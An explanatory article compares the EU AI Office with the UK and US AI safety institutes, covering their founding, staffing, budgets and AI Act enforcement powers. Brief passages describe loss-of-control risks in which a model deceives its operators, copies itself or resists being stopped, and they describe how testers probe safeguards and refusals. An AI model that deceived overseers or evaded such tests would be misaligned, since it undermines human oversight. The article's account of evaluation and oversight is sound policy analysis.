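# The EU AI Office and the non-regulatory AI safety institutes of the UK and the US

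## A regulator and two testing institutes: how they came about in 2023

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises the companies behind general-purpose AI models, such as those that run ChatGPT and its competitors. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from those companies, test their models and propose fines. The United Kingdom and the United States each have a government body that tests many of the same models but cannot order a company to do anything. Both countries announced these bodies in the autumn of 2023 as AI Safety Institutes. The British one (UK AISI) became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June.

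### Models, tests and powers

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, from translating a letter to writing software, and other companies can build it into their own products. This makes it awkward to regulate, because the AI Act classifies most AI systems by what people use them for. The Act treats a system that helps to recruit staff as high-risk, for example, but not a spam filter. A general-purpose model may end up inside either product, so it does not fit this classification.

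In 2023 governments had not agreed on a term for such models, and the terms they used did not cover quite the same thing. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), in the Federal Register, used "dual-use foundation models" only for large models that did well, or could easily be made to do well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping a non-expert to acquire a biological weapon. *A Deeper Look into the EU AI Act Trilogues* (Waem and Demircan, 2023) explains that the European Parliament defined a "foundation model" by its broad training data, general output and many possible uses. British ministers used "frontier AI" to mean, roughly, the most capable models at the time.

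An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. A tester might measure how much the model helps a beginner break into a computer network, or try to trick it into answering questions that its maker trained it to refuse. Opinions differ on what should follow from a bad result. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), defined evaluations as a way to improve understanding, not to set a pass mark or conditions for releasing a model. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, see the practical value of evaluations in tests whose results trigger an action decided in advance.

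Somebody must be able to require that action. An advisory body can tell a company and the public what it found, but the company decides whether to act. It also needs the company's permission to test an unreleased model. A regulator with legal powers to compel can require the company to hand over documents and give access to the model, order changes, and fine a company that refuses.

### The UK turns a taskforce into an institute

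The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute on 2 November, keeping its researchers and its chair, Ian Hogarth. The taskforce had also been responsible for finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British AI capability. That work stayed in the department, as Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, so the institute started with only safety testing and research.

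Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had announced the plan a week earlier. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) argued that only the developers were testing their models for safety, that competition pushed them to build quickly, and that the state should not leave them "marking their own homework". He added that only governments can properly assess risks to national security. But he did not propose a law. He said that not rushing to regulate was a point of principle, because Britain should encourage innovation, and he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

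Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute objected the same day, in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023). He called the idea that we do not understand AI overly bleak, and said it ignored much research on how AI works and on its social and ethical risks. His objection seems right for harms such as biased decisions, but it is weaker on the taskforce's main question, what the next model would be able to do, because according to Sunak, even the developers did not always know.

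The launch took place on the second day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Sunak had invited China as well as the leading AI companies, and the United States sent Vice President Kamala Harris and the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo. The attending governments agreed in the Bletchley Declaration that the most capable models pose particular risks, partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns. They also agreed to cooperate on safety testing, as UKAuthority reported in *UK Government launches AI Safety Institute*, and to have a group of academics under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio write a report on the state of the science. UK AISI would house the report's secretariat.

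Ministers created the institute without an Act of Parliament. The technology secretary informed a House of Lords committee by letter (Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, described a move to "a more permanent structure"), and the department published a policy paper with the mandate. The institute would evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic research on safety, and pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. The department expected the early evaluations to cover four areas:

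- misuse, for example in cybercrime or in chemistry and biology
- effects on society, such as bias and manipulation
- the strength of a system's safeguards
- loss of control, meaning a model that deceives its operators, copies itself or adapts to human attempts to stop it

The department also stated that the institute "is not a regulator" and would not determine government regulation, designate any system as safe, or be responsible for a decision to release one.

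The institute therefore depended on access that companies chose to give. The leading companies had pledged priority access to the taskforce, and the department wrote that it would seek the same for the institute. Funding was less of a concern, because the government committed to matching the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed that much. The government also gave the institute priority use of the state's new computing facilities.

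### An executive order and a standards agency

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened. An executive order directs the federal government using powers the president already has, so Biden did not need a vote in Congress. He gave the speed of AI progress as the reason for urgency. The order made it policy that AI systems should undergo reliable, standardised evaluations before use. It gave much of the work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency inside the Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST had 270 days to produce guidelines for developing AI safely and to start work on benchmarks for evaluating and auditing what AI can do, according to a section-by-section summary, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

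Raimondo announced an American institute on the first day at Bletchley. She said that the government could not do the work alone and that the private sector "must step up" (Rappler, *US to launch AI safety institute*), and she promised a formal partnership with the British. The U.S. Department of Commerce placed the new institute within NIST (*Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). It would focus more on standards than the British institute did, helping to develop them for the safety, security and testing of models and for authenticating AI-generated content. It would also provide environments in which researchers could test for risks. The next day NIST (2023) called for members for a consortium to support this work, and by the following July the consortium had 280 members.

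The order did impose some requirements. Waem and Demircan noted that developers had to report to the government the results of their red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its flaws. NIST's *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities* described the department's role as a combination of reporting requirements and voluntary measures. But the department gave the institute no enforcement tasks.

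Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, defended this arrangement in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), a public interview at the think tank CSIS. She argued that the institute was not a regulator because the most advanced models were so new and changed so fast that it had to be nimble. NIST suited it, she said, because the agency had a long record of scientific research, and in a young field research, testing and guidance should inform one another. She also thought that companies wanted to get safety right, since an accident could block innovation across the industry. Her interviewer, Gregory Allen, asked why, in that case, the government needed to be involved. Kelly cited the stakes, the government's expertise on cyber and biological threats, and the lack of a common standard among laboratories. These are good reasons for a government to test models, but they leave open what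 it should do when a company dislikes the findings.

By August 2024 the institute had voluntary agreements with two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, for joint research on evaluating models, which NIST announced as "just the start". Araujo and colleagues put its budget that autumn at $10 million and its staff at around a dozen. They thought the early institutes had benefited from having no regulatory powers, which spared them bureaucracy and political fights. They also thought companies had a reason to cooperate, since refusing might bring stricter rules. If that is right, part of the institutes' influence came from the possibility that others would regulate.

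Another weakness of executive action is that the next president can undo it. The policy database AGORA now lists the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* as defunct.

### The EU gives the job to the Commission

The EU was already drafting a law when it took up the same models. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without any specific duties for general-purpose models, and ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made that gap hard to ignore. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted rules for general-purpose *systems* that might end up in high-risk uses, with the Commission specifying the requirements later. Parliament's 2023 version went further and regulated the models themselves, before anyone built them into a product. Developers would have had to control the quality of their data, limit energy use and register each model in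 an EU database. Waem and Demircan called these obligations the first of their kind and reported a lot of resistance from developers.

The EU institutions also disagreed about enforcement. None of them wanted Brussels to enforce the whole Act, and enforcement would fall mainly to national authorities. Parliament wanted an AI Office, set up as a separate legal entity, to monitor foundation models, while the Council preferred a board where member states would consult one another. The negotiators had precedents in competition law, where the Commission itself handles cases above certain thresholds, and in data protection, where national authorities do nearly everything. Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, concluded that no member state alone could properly handle companies as powerful as those developing foundation models.

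Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, moved towards that view on 7 November. *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (Akin, 2023) summarises its proposal, under which the Commission alone could investigate and enforce certain duties on foundation models. The Commission could require access to a model, and would have to use red teams for the most capable ones. If it found a violation, it could impose sanctions or order the provider to comply.

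Then the talks nearly collapsed. France and Germany argued that the rules would hurt home-grown companies such as the French start-up Mistral, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. Italy supported them, as Kohn and van Neerven (2023) noted in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*. Their complaint was about the burden of the rules rather than who should enforce them.

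On 28 November the presidency sent the member states' ambassadors a compromise, set out in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It kept the duties for most models light and added more for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The draft presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), a figure that the negotiators later lowered. It also presumed that a model had a significant impact on the EU market once it had 10,000 registered business users there. The presidency argued that rules for models required more centralised enforcement. National authorities would continue to supervise AI systems. The draft placed the AI Office inside the Commission, which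 the presidency considered the most effective use of resources, and dropped the separate legal entity that Parliament had proposed.

The single market explains much of this logic. A provider can offer one model in all 27 countries at once, under an Act that applies the same way in each. With national enforcement, each country would have needed specialists to examine that model, and they could have reached different conclusions. Waem and Demircan, lawyers at DLA Piper, argued that more centralisation than in data protection would give companies legal certainty, and that further fragmentation could scare investors away. *Recital 162* of the adopted law, on the European Commission's AI Act site, gives the reason as making the best use of "centralised Union expertise and synergies at Union level".

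In a 22-hour session on 6 and 7 December, Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on rules for foundation models that were close to a compromise proposed by the Commission, as Agence Europe reported in *After more than 32 hours of discussions*. A deal on the whole Act followed, and the European Commission set out its terms in *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*. All general-purpose models would carry transparency duties. Providers of very powerful models would also have to manage risks, monitor serious incidents, evaluate their models and run adversarial tests on them. The Commission expected the Office and the national authorities to be the first bodies in the world to enforce binding rules on AI. It created the Office by a decision of 24 January 2024. Under the Act's definition, given in the notes to *Recital 162*, every reference to the AI Office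 means the Commission.

European lawmakers knew no more about future models than Sunak did, but in effect they put the power to compel into law first and planned to learn afterwards. They wrote the duties in general terms, left the detail to a code of practice that companies, scientists and civil society would help to draft, and provided for a scientific panel of independent experts to warn the Office of systemic risks.

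| | UK AI Safety Institute | US AI Safety Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding date | 2 November 2023 | Announced 1 November 2023 | 24 January 2024 |
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | European Commission |
| Legal basis | Government decision, no statute | Department's decision, in support of Executive Order 14110 | Commission decision; powers from the AI Act |
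| Main task | Testing advanced AI and safety research | Standards, guidance and testing | Supervising providers of general-purpose models |
| Power to compel | None | None | Yes: information, model evaluations, corrective measures, and fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

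## The AI Office and its safety unit, 2024 to 2026

The Commission set up the AI Office before the AI Act became law so that staff could start preparing while Parliament and the Council finished the legislation. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* took effect on 21 February, more than five months before the Act. The Commission could act this quickly because it was only rearranging its own departments. To create a separate EU agency, it would have had to propose another law.

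### A directorate of the Commission

The Office sits in DG CONNECT, the Commission's directorate-general for digital policy, and comes under that department's annual management plan. Part of the Office already existed, and the law firm CMS noted that DG CONNECT was reorganising its Directorate A to house it from 16 June 2024. Lucilla Sioli, until then the Commission's director for AI and digital industry, became its head. Despite its name, the Office is not a "European Office" under the EU's financial rules, according to a footnote in the founding decision.

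The founding decision provided no new posts. Officials had to come from within DG CONNECT, and the money for contract staff had to come from the administrative funds of the Digital Europe Programme, which pays for digital projects across the EU. To grow, the Office has to compete with the Commission's other departments in the yearly budget round.

The Office also cannot decide its own cases, although it can investigate a company, test its model and help prepare the Commission's decision. The commissioners who would approve a fine on an American AI company also have to deal with Washington on other matters. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another digital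 law. An independent agency would probably feel this pressure less, but it might also find it harder to stand up to a company of Google's size.

The European Commission told the Office to speed up the use of trustworthy AI and support the EU's competitiveness, in addition to its enforcement work. The British government had taken this kind of work away from its taskforce when it turned the taskforce into an institute.

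### What the safety and compliance units do

On 29 May 2024 the Commission announced five units and two advisers for the AI Office, with one adviser for science and one for international affairs. It planned for 140 staff and still had to recruit about 80 of them, according to Euronews (2024). Three of the units, which covered research excellence and robotics, innovation and policy coordination, and "AI for societal good", had little to do with supervising AI companies. The Commission's *European AI Office* page lists a sixth unit, added later, for health and life science. Most of the Office's staff therefore do not supervise the companies that make general-purpose models, so its total headcount is a poor guide to its strength as a regulator.

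Supervision falls to the other two units. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024), the regulation and compliance unit would contribute to investigations and handle sanctions, while the safety unit would identify systemic risks and ways to reduce them. The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026) advertises a post for a lawyer in the compliance unit, who would monitor compliance, advise on procedure, and contribute to guidelines, codes of practice and standards for the whole Act. The safety unit focuses more narrowly on the most advanced models and how the companies behind them manage dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

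The two units are meant to work together on cases. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for about 40 contract staff for these units, describes case teams that mix technical, policy and legal specialists. Suppose the Office suspects that a model gives too much help to hackers. Technical staff could measure how much help it gives and test whether its safeguards hold. Lawyers would work out whether the provider had broken a duty under the Act and draft a decision that could withstand a court challenge. The safety unit's specialists can therefore be part of an investigation from the start, rather than only supplying reports to the enforcers.

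### Is the safety unit the EU's own safety institute?

People who follow AI policy often compare the AI Office's safety unit to an AI safety institute, and for much of its technical work the comparison is fair. The 2026 recruitment call is for specialists who can build and run tests of what models can do and look for ways around a model's safeguards. It lists expertise in chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, which overlaps heavily with what UK AISI set out to test in 2023.

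According to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026), the Office also conducts and commissions research on the risks of AI and represents the Commission in the international network that the UK and US institutes belong to. These are functions of the Office as a whole. Unlike the UK and US institutes, the safety unit has no founding mandate of its own. The adviser for international affairs is also not part of the unit.

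The American institute's work on standards has no close equivalent in the safety unit either. Separate European standards bodies write the technical standards for the AI Act. The Office coordinates with them, and the compliance unit's lawyers contribute. Sunak had given national security as a main reason for the state to test AI at all, but the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

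The biggest difference is that UK AISI can only advise when it finds weak safeguards, whereas the same finding by the safety unit can become evidence in a case that ends with an order or a fine. This gives the company a stronger reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to be careful about what information it volunteers. Araujo and colleagues had thought that the early institutes benefited from having no regulatory powers, a reassurance the safety unit cannot offer companies. The unit seems more accurately described as the technical arm of a regulator than as an institute.

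### Early hires and long vacancies

The Office hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds, in March and July 2024, according to Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The safety unit's first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and the think tank RAND. Simon Möller came from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI. At least two of the Office's staff left for UK AISI in 2025.

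The two senior posts took much longer. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) reported that in June 2024 the Office had filled every management position except head of the safety unit and lead scientific adviser, and did not expect to announce those before the summer. Later that year, the think tank Centre for Future Generations was worried. It pointed out that the American institute had hired Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, as head of AI safety within about three months, and that UK AISI had by then recruited people with a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI companies.

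The safety unit had no head for 18 months. The Commission then appointed Matthieu Delescluse (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*), choosing someone with two decades of experience in digital policy rather than a scientist from an AI laboratory. That background may suit a unit whose findings have to hold up in a legal procedure, but it is not what the Centre for Future Generations had in mind. He arrived after the unit had recruited its first specialists and the Commission had completed the code of practice, so he had little chance to influence either.

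The Commission took even longer to find the lead scientific adviser, who leads the Office's scientific work on general-purpose models and works closely with the safety unit on testing. It looked among its own staff, as MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* reported, and advertised the post in late 2024. By May 2025 it had received dozens of applications but had not filled the post, according to Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*. The European Commission reported Alessandro Abate's appointment in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published the day after the Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026. Abate is a professor at Oxford who works on the verification and control of systems that behave partly at random, according to the University of Oxford's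 *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. Verification means proving that a system will stay within set limits, so his field is closely related to the Office's work, although nobody can yet prove such things about a large language model.

### Pay, passports and procedure

Salaries partly explain the slow hiring. Transformer found that the Office's job adverts in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, with very low tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said that this would be good pay in almost any other sector in any EU country. But technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars. The Commission's pay scales are also rigid, while UK AISI has been able to pay more than the civil service normally does.

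The pay gap with industry cannot fully explain the AI Office's hiring difficulties, because UK AISI cannot match million-dollar pay either. The hiring procedure also matters. A candidate for a contract post has to register in the EU's recruitment database, pass a computer-based test and an interview, and have a medical check. They must know one EU language thoroughly and a second well enough to work in it. The first contract lasts a year, and the Commission can extend it to six years at most. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI regulation, told Transformer that some candidates took other jobs while they waited.

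The 2026 notices for contract staff also require EU citizenship, which excludes most of the world's AI specialists, including Britons who don't also hold an EU passport. UK AISI tells applicants that it can take nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. The Commission has said that EU rules allow exceptions, but it has good reason to be wary of using them. In 2023 it chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist, and she withdrew after objections from President Emmanuel Macron of France, among others. According to Kroet, the Commission preferred a European for the post of scientific adviser.

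Transformer also reported pressure to balance the staff across the 27 member states. In its notice for the legal post, the European Commission only encourages applications from 14 countries underrepresented in its workforce, including Germany and the Netherlands. It reserves no places and promises to recruit on merit. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thought the pressure was an unspoken political wish rather than a requirement. If so, it would be hard to measure how much it has slowed hiring.

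The Office as a whole had about 100 people in May 2025 and planned to have 140 by the end of that year. It passed 140 in the first half of 2026, two years after the Commission first announced that number.

### How many people work on safety

Sources from the summer of 2026 give different sizes for the safety unit. In June Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a Polish member of Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work*. On 28 July The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the unit at 36 people. Two days later Soares cited a Commission official who counted 145 staff in all, with 38 in safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. In August Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing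 New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gave a combined total of 71 for those two units.

A few people joining or leaving would explain the gaps between the July and August numbers. Virkkunen's "over 40" is harder to reconcile with these. She may have included trainees or staff on loan from national governments, whom other counts leave out, or some people may have left after June. The Commission does not appear to have shrunk the unit just before enforcement began, because the New York Times still reported about 40 people in late September. The official's figure of 38 is probably the best one, since it came with figures for the whole Office and the compliance unit on the same day.

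This also explains a lower estimate from Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI, who told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement. That is roughly the size of either unit alone. Both units contribute to cases, so about 70 is a fairer number, although the compliance unit spends some of its time on parts of the Act unrelated to general-purpose models.

### Staff, money and computers compared

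| | EU AI Office | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 145, with 38 in the safety unit (July 2026) | About 250 (August 2025) |
| Technical staff | More than half of the safety unit | About 90 |
| Starting money | €46.5 million | £100 million |
| Pay | EU pay scales, with low tax | Above usual civil service rates |
| Who can apply | EU citizens, for contract posts | Nearly all nationalities, for many technical roles |
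| Computing | Cooperation with the EU's supercomputing body | Priority use of the state's new facilities |

The British institute's figures are its own, as reported by Transformer, and are almost a year older than the Office's. Comparing the Office's 145 people with the institute's 250 understates the gap, because all of UK AISI works on understanding advanced AI, while the Office's total includes people who promote robotics and AI in health care. The safety unit's 38 people are a better match, and they come to less than a sixth of the institute's staff.

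The two sums of money are less comparable. The £100 million was for the whole British taskforce, not only for its safety work. But the institute also has the government's conditional promise of funding to the end of the decade, and the Office has no such promise. Nor does it have a similar promise of computing. The Commission's founding decision requires the Office to cooperate with the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, which runs the EU's supercomputers, but does not reserve computing time for testing models.

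The American institute that Araujo and colleagues described was far smaller than either, with $10 million and a dozen or so staff, but it still won agreements with leading developers. Those figures predate the change of president and the new name, so they are a poor guide to CAISI in 2026.

Ian Hogarth, the British institute's chair, told Transformer that its founders had freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy so that it could work like one of the "great startups within government". Uuk found it hard to understand why the Office was less ambitious than a body with no law to enforce. Hogarth's explanation seems more useful, because he describes something the Commission could copy. The Commission could exempt a specialised unit from some of its own hiring rules, but it would need the member states and Parliament to agree to any change to the staff regulations.

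### Buying evaluations from outside

Like other Commission departments, the Office can contract out some of its testing by tender, inviting organisations to bid for the work. The AI part of the Digital Europe Programme funds these contracts. The 2026 recruitment call includes operations staff to help with procurement and manage contracts, and The Next Web refers to the Office's "external evaluators" as already at work.

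Contracting out tests is a sensible way around the hiring rules. A testing company in London or California can set its own salaries and hire people who aren't EU citizens. The Office could buy a test of biological risks from one contractor and a test of hacking skills from another, without recruiting a permanent team for each. It can also draw on experts from the scientific panel, and its founding decision requires it to work on testing with the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a group of specialists elsewhere in the Commission.

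Hiring contractors has limits. Office staff still have to specify each test and judge whether the result would hold up against a company's excellent lawyers. There are also few suitable bidders. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, considers the pool of independent evaluators who can assess the most advanced models even thinner than the Office's own staff. Contractors also need access to the models. The Next Web reported that in the months before August 2026, both the Office and its evaluators had trouble getting access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

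### How many would be enough?

The best-known estimate comes from the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph cites it for the finding that the Office's planned staff and budget look inadequate for the enforcement work ahead, but does not explain how the number was calculated, so it is better to treat 160 as an informed judgement than as a measured requirement. Axel Voss, a German member of Parliament, had argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units needed at least 200 people between them.

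The Commission plans to add staff, but more slowly than either figure implies. It has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, and its recruitment call mentions about 40 openings over 2027. The posts still depended on the 2027 budget, and the Commission reserved the right to postpone or stop the recruitment, so McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, was premature in describing the 38 as a team that the EU had just rolled out. If the Commission fills every post and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 110 people, which is a large increase but still 50 short of Pour Demain's number.

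Some of the AI Office's new staff will take on new tasks, so the number of people watching for systemic risks may not grow as much as the Office does. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. According to a summary from the Council of the EU, one change would give the Office oversight of many AI systems built on general-purpose models or embedded in very large online platforms. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Office then planned to hire another 53 people, partly to handle these tasks. By August 2026 the Office was responsible for systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, which would include a chatbot like ChatGPT.

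Members of Parliament have continued to press the Commission on the Office's capacity. On 18 May 2026 five members from several political groups, including Voss, wrote that the Office's resources did not seem to match the scale of its tasks. The Commission gave its main answer on capacity in June, when Virkkunen replied to the Polish member. She said that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency and a separate cybersecurity unit in DG CONNECT could help. She added that from August companies would have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, give access to their models.

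Virkkunen's last point identifies a real advantage that the Office has over UK AISI. Companies have to hand over their own test results, which saves the Office some of the work of producing them. But somebody still has to read the documents and notice what is missing, and Virkkunen did not say how many people that would take. Voss was not satisfied. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by early October, after a summer of hacking incidents involving AI agents, he was complaining that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving field.

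## What the AI Act lets the Office do, and what an institute can do instead

The Office normally has to show that a company has failed to meet a duty in the AI Act, or that the Office's own tests have uncovered a serious systemic risk, before it can order the company to change a model.

### What providers must do

Under *Article 53*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, every provider of a general-purpose model has to:

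- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the Office on request
- tell companies that build the model into their own products what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before offering the model there. The first two duties do not apply to open-source models, which anyone may download, use and change, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

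The Commission uses the amount of computing used in training as a rough guide to which models count as general-purpose AI. According to its *General FAQ*, a model will normally qualify if it can produce language, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations. A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Very few businesses will come near that, so most can leave a provider's duties to the original developer.

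*Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the AI Act, gives providers of models with systemic risk four more duties. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, assess and reduce the systemic risks it could cause in the EU, and report serious incidents to the Office without undue delay. They must also protect the model and the computers it runs on from attackers, because a thief with a copy of the model could strip out its safeguards. Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the code of practice or by convincing the Commission that another method is good enough.

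These articles don't require a company to get the Office's approval before releasing a model. Developers still assess their own models, or "mark their own homework", in Sunak's phrase, but the Office can ask to see those assessments and do its own.

### The threshold of 10^25 operations

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

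The FAQ describes 10^23 operations as typical for training a model with a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on a large dataset. The computing needed for training grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. A model with 100 billion parameters and the same data, or one with 10 billion parameters and ten times the data, would therefore need about 100 times as much, or 10^25 operations.

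A developer can work out this number before anyone has tested the model, and usually before training starts, so it is useful as an early warning. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. But the number only measures how much computing goes into training, so a dangerous model trained efficiently could stay below the threshold, and a mediocre one trained wastefully could pass it.

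Under the Act, the Commission can place a model below the threshold in the category that carries extra duties if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that it does not belong in the category. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model reached the threshold, so a company cannot delay them by raising a weak objection. The Commission also has to update the threshold when technology makes it out of date, although Parliament or the Council can block the change.

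The scientific panel can start the designation process. The European Commission reported in August 2026 that the panel has 60 independent experts and first met shortly before enforcement began. Its main tool is a "qualified alert", a formal warning to the Office that a model poses a systemic risk or belongs in the category. An alert can also lead the Office to test a model, and the panel can ask the Commission to demand information that the experts need for their work. In each case the Commission decides whether to act, so the panel's influence probably depends on how awkward it would be for the Commission to ignore experts it chose.

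### When the rules apply

Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to investigate and fine them began only on 2 August 2026. The Commission promised that for the first year it would treat signatories of the code of practice as acting in good faith, even if they had not yet fully implemented it.

Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises companies to work out which of their models get this extra time and to document their reasons. The delay should affect systemic risk less than paperwork, because AI companies replace their best models quickly and most of the models with extra time will no longer be among the most capable by then.

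### From a question to a recall

The Office will usually talk to a company before it uses any formal power. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the Office's first tool of choice. The Office had held these talks with providers since 2025, and the Commission wrote that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". From August, however, a company could no longer end the matter by declining to talk.

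The Act also says the Office may open a "structured dialogue" with a company before demanding documents, access to a model, or changes. A company cannot insist on a dialogue to delay a formal demand.

**Requests for information.** Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation a provider must already keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. In its request, the Commission must state the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline and the fines for a misleading answer. A lawyer may reply on the provider's behalf, but the provider remains responsible for errors and omissions.

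The main difficulty is knowing what to ask for. Tips can help, and the Office has one confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on a model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules.

**Evaluations.** Under *Article 92*, the Office can test a model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, and in that case the Act does not require it to request information first. In both cases, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can ask for access through an API, the connection software developers use to send a model questions, or through other technical means, including the source code.

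*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, specifies what "other technical means" could include. The Commission may ask for the model's weights (the parameters set by training) and for access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. It may also ask to inspect and change the model's internal state while the model runs, and can demand as much access as the company gives its own employees.

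The type of access matters because an API shows a tester only the model's answers. A tester with the weights can also look for knowledge that the model normally refuses to share, or check how easily someone could train the refusals away. The Commission can also make the provider stop logging the Commission's tests. Otherwise the provider could read the questions and fix those particular answers without fixing the underlying problem.

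The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It has to consider whether they have had a contract with any AI provider in the past 12 months, and the company can object if it thinks an expert is not independent. Experts without such contracts could be hard to find, because there are few good evaluators and AI companies are likely customers for their work. But the Commission only has to take the contracts into account, so it still has some room to appoint an expert who has had one.

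It is less clear how early the Office can demand access. Article 92 contains no rule that the Commission can demand to evaluate models before they are released in the EU, although The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that it can. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market, so a company could argue that a demand for an unreleased model comes too soon. The Commission interprets "placing on the market" broadly enough to include some internal use that is essential for providing a service to others. That interpretation would support a demand for access to a model already used in this way, but probably not to one that only the company's researchers use.

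Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are called requests, the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. It can request measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", which is one reason why the Office needs people who can test models.

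A recall is also less effective if a company has published the model's weights, because it can take down the official copy but cannot retrieve the ones people have already downloaded. A company that runs its model only on its own servers can stop offering it to Europeans within hours.

The provider of a model with systemic risk can often avoid an order by offering commitments to reduce the risk during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make these commitments binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle a case without a formal finding that they broke the law. The company avoids a fine, and the Commission gets a result without years in court. However, the Commission may accept vague promises in order to finish quickly. It can reopen proceedings if the company breaks its commitments or they don't work.

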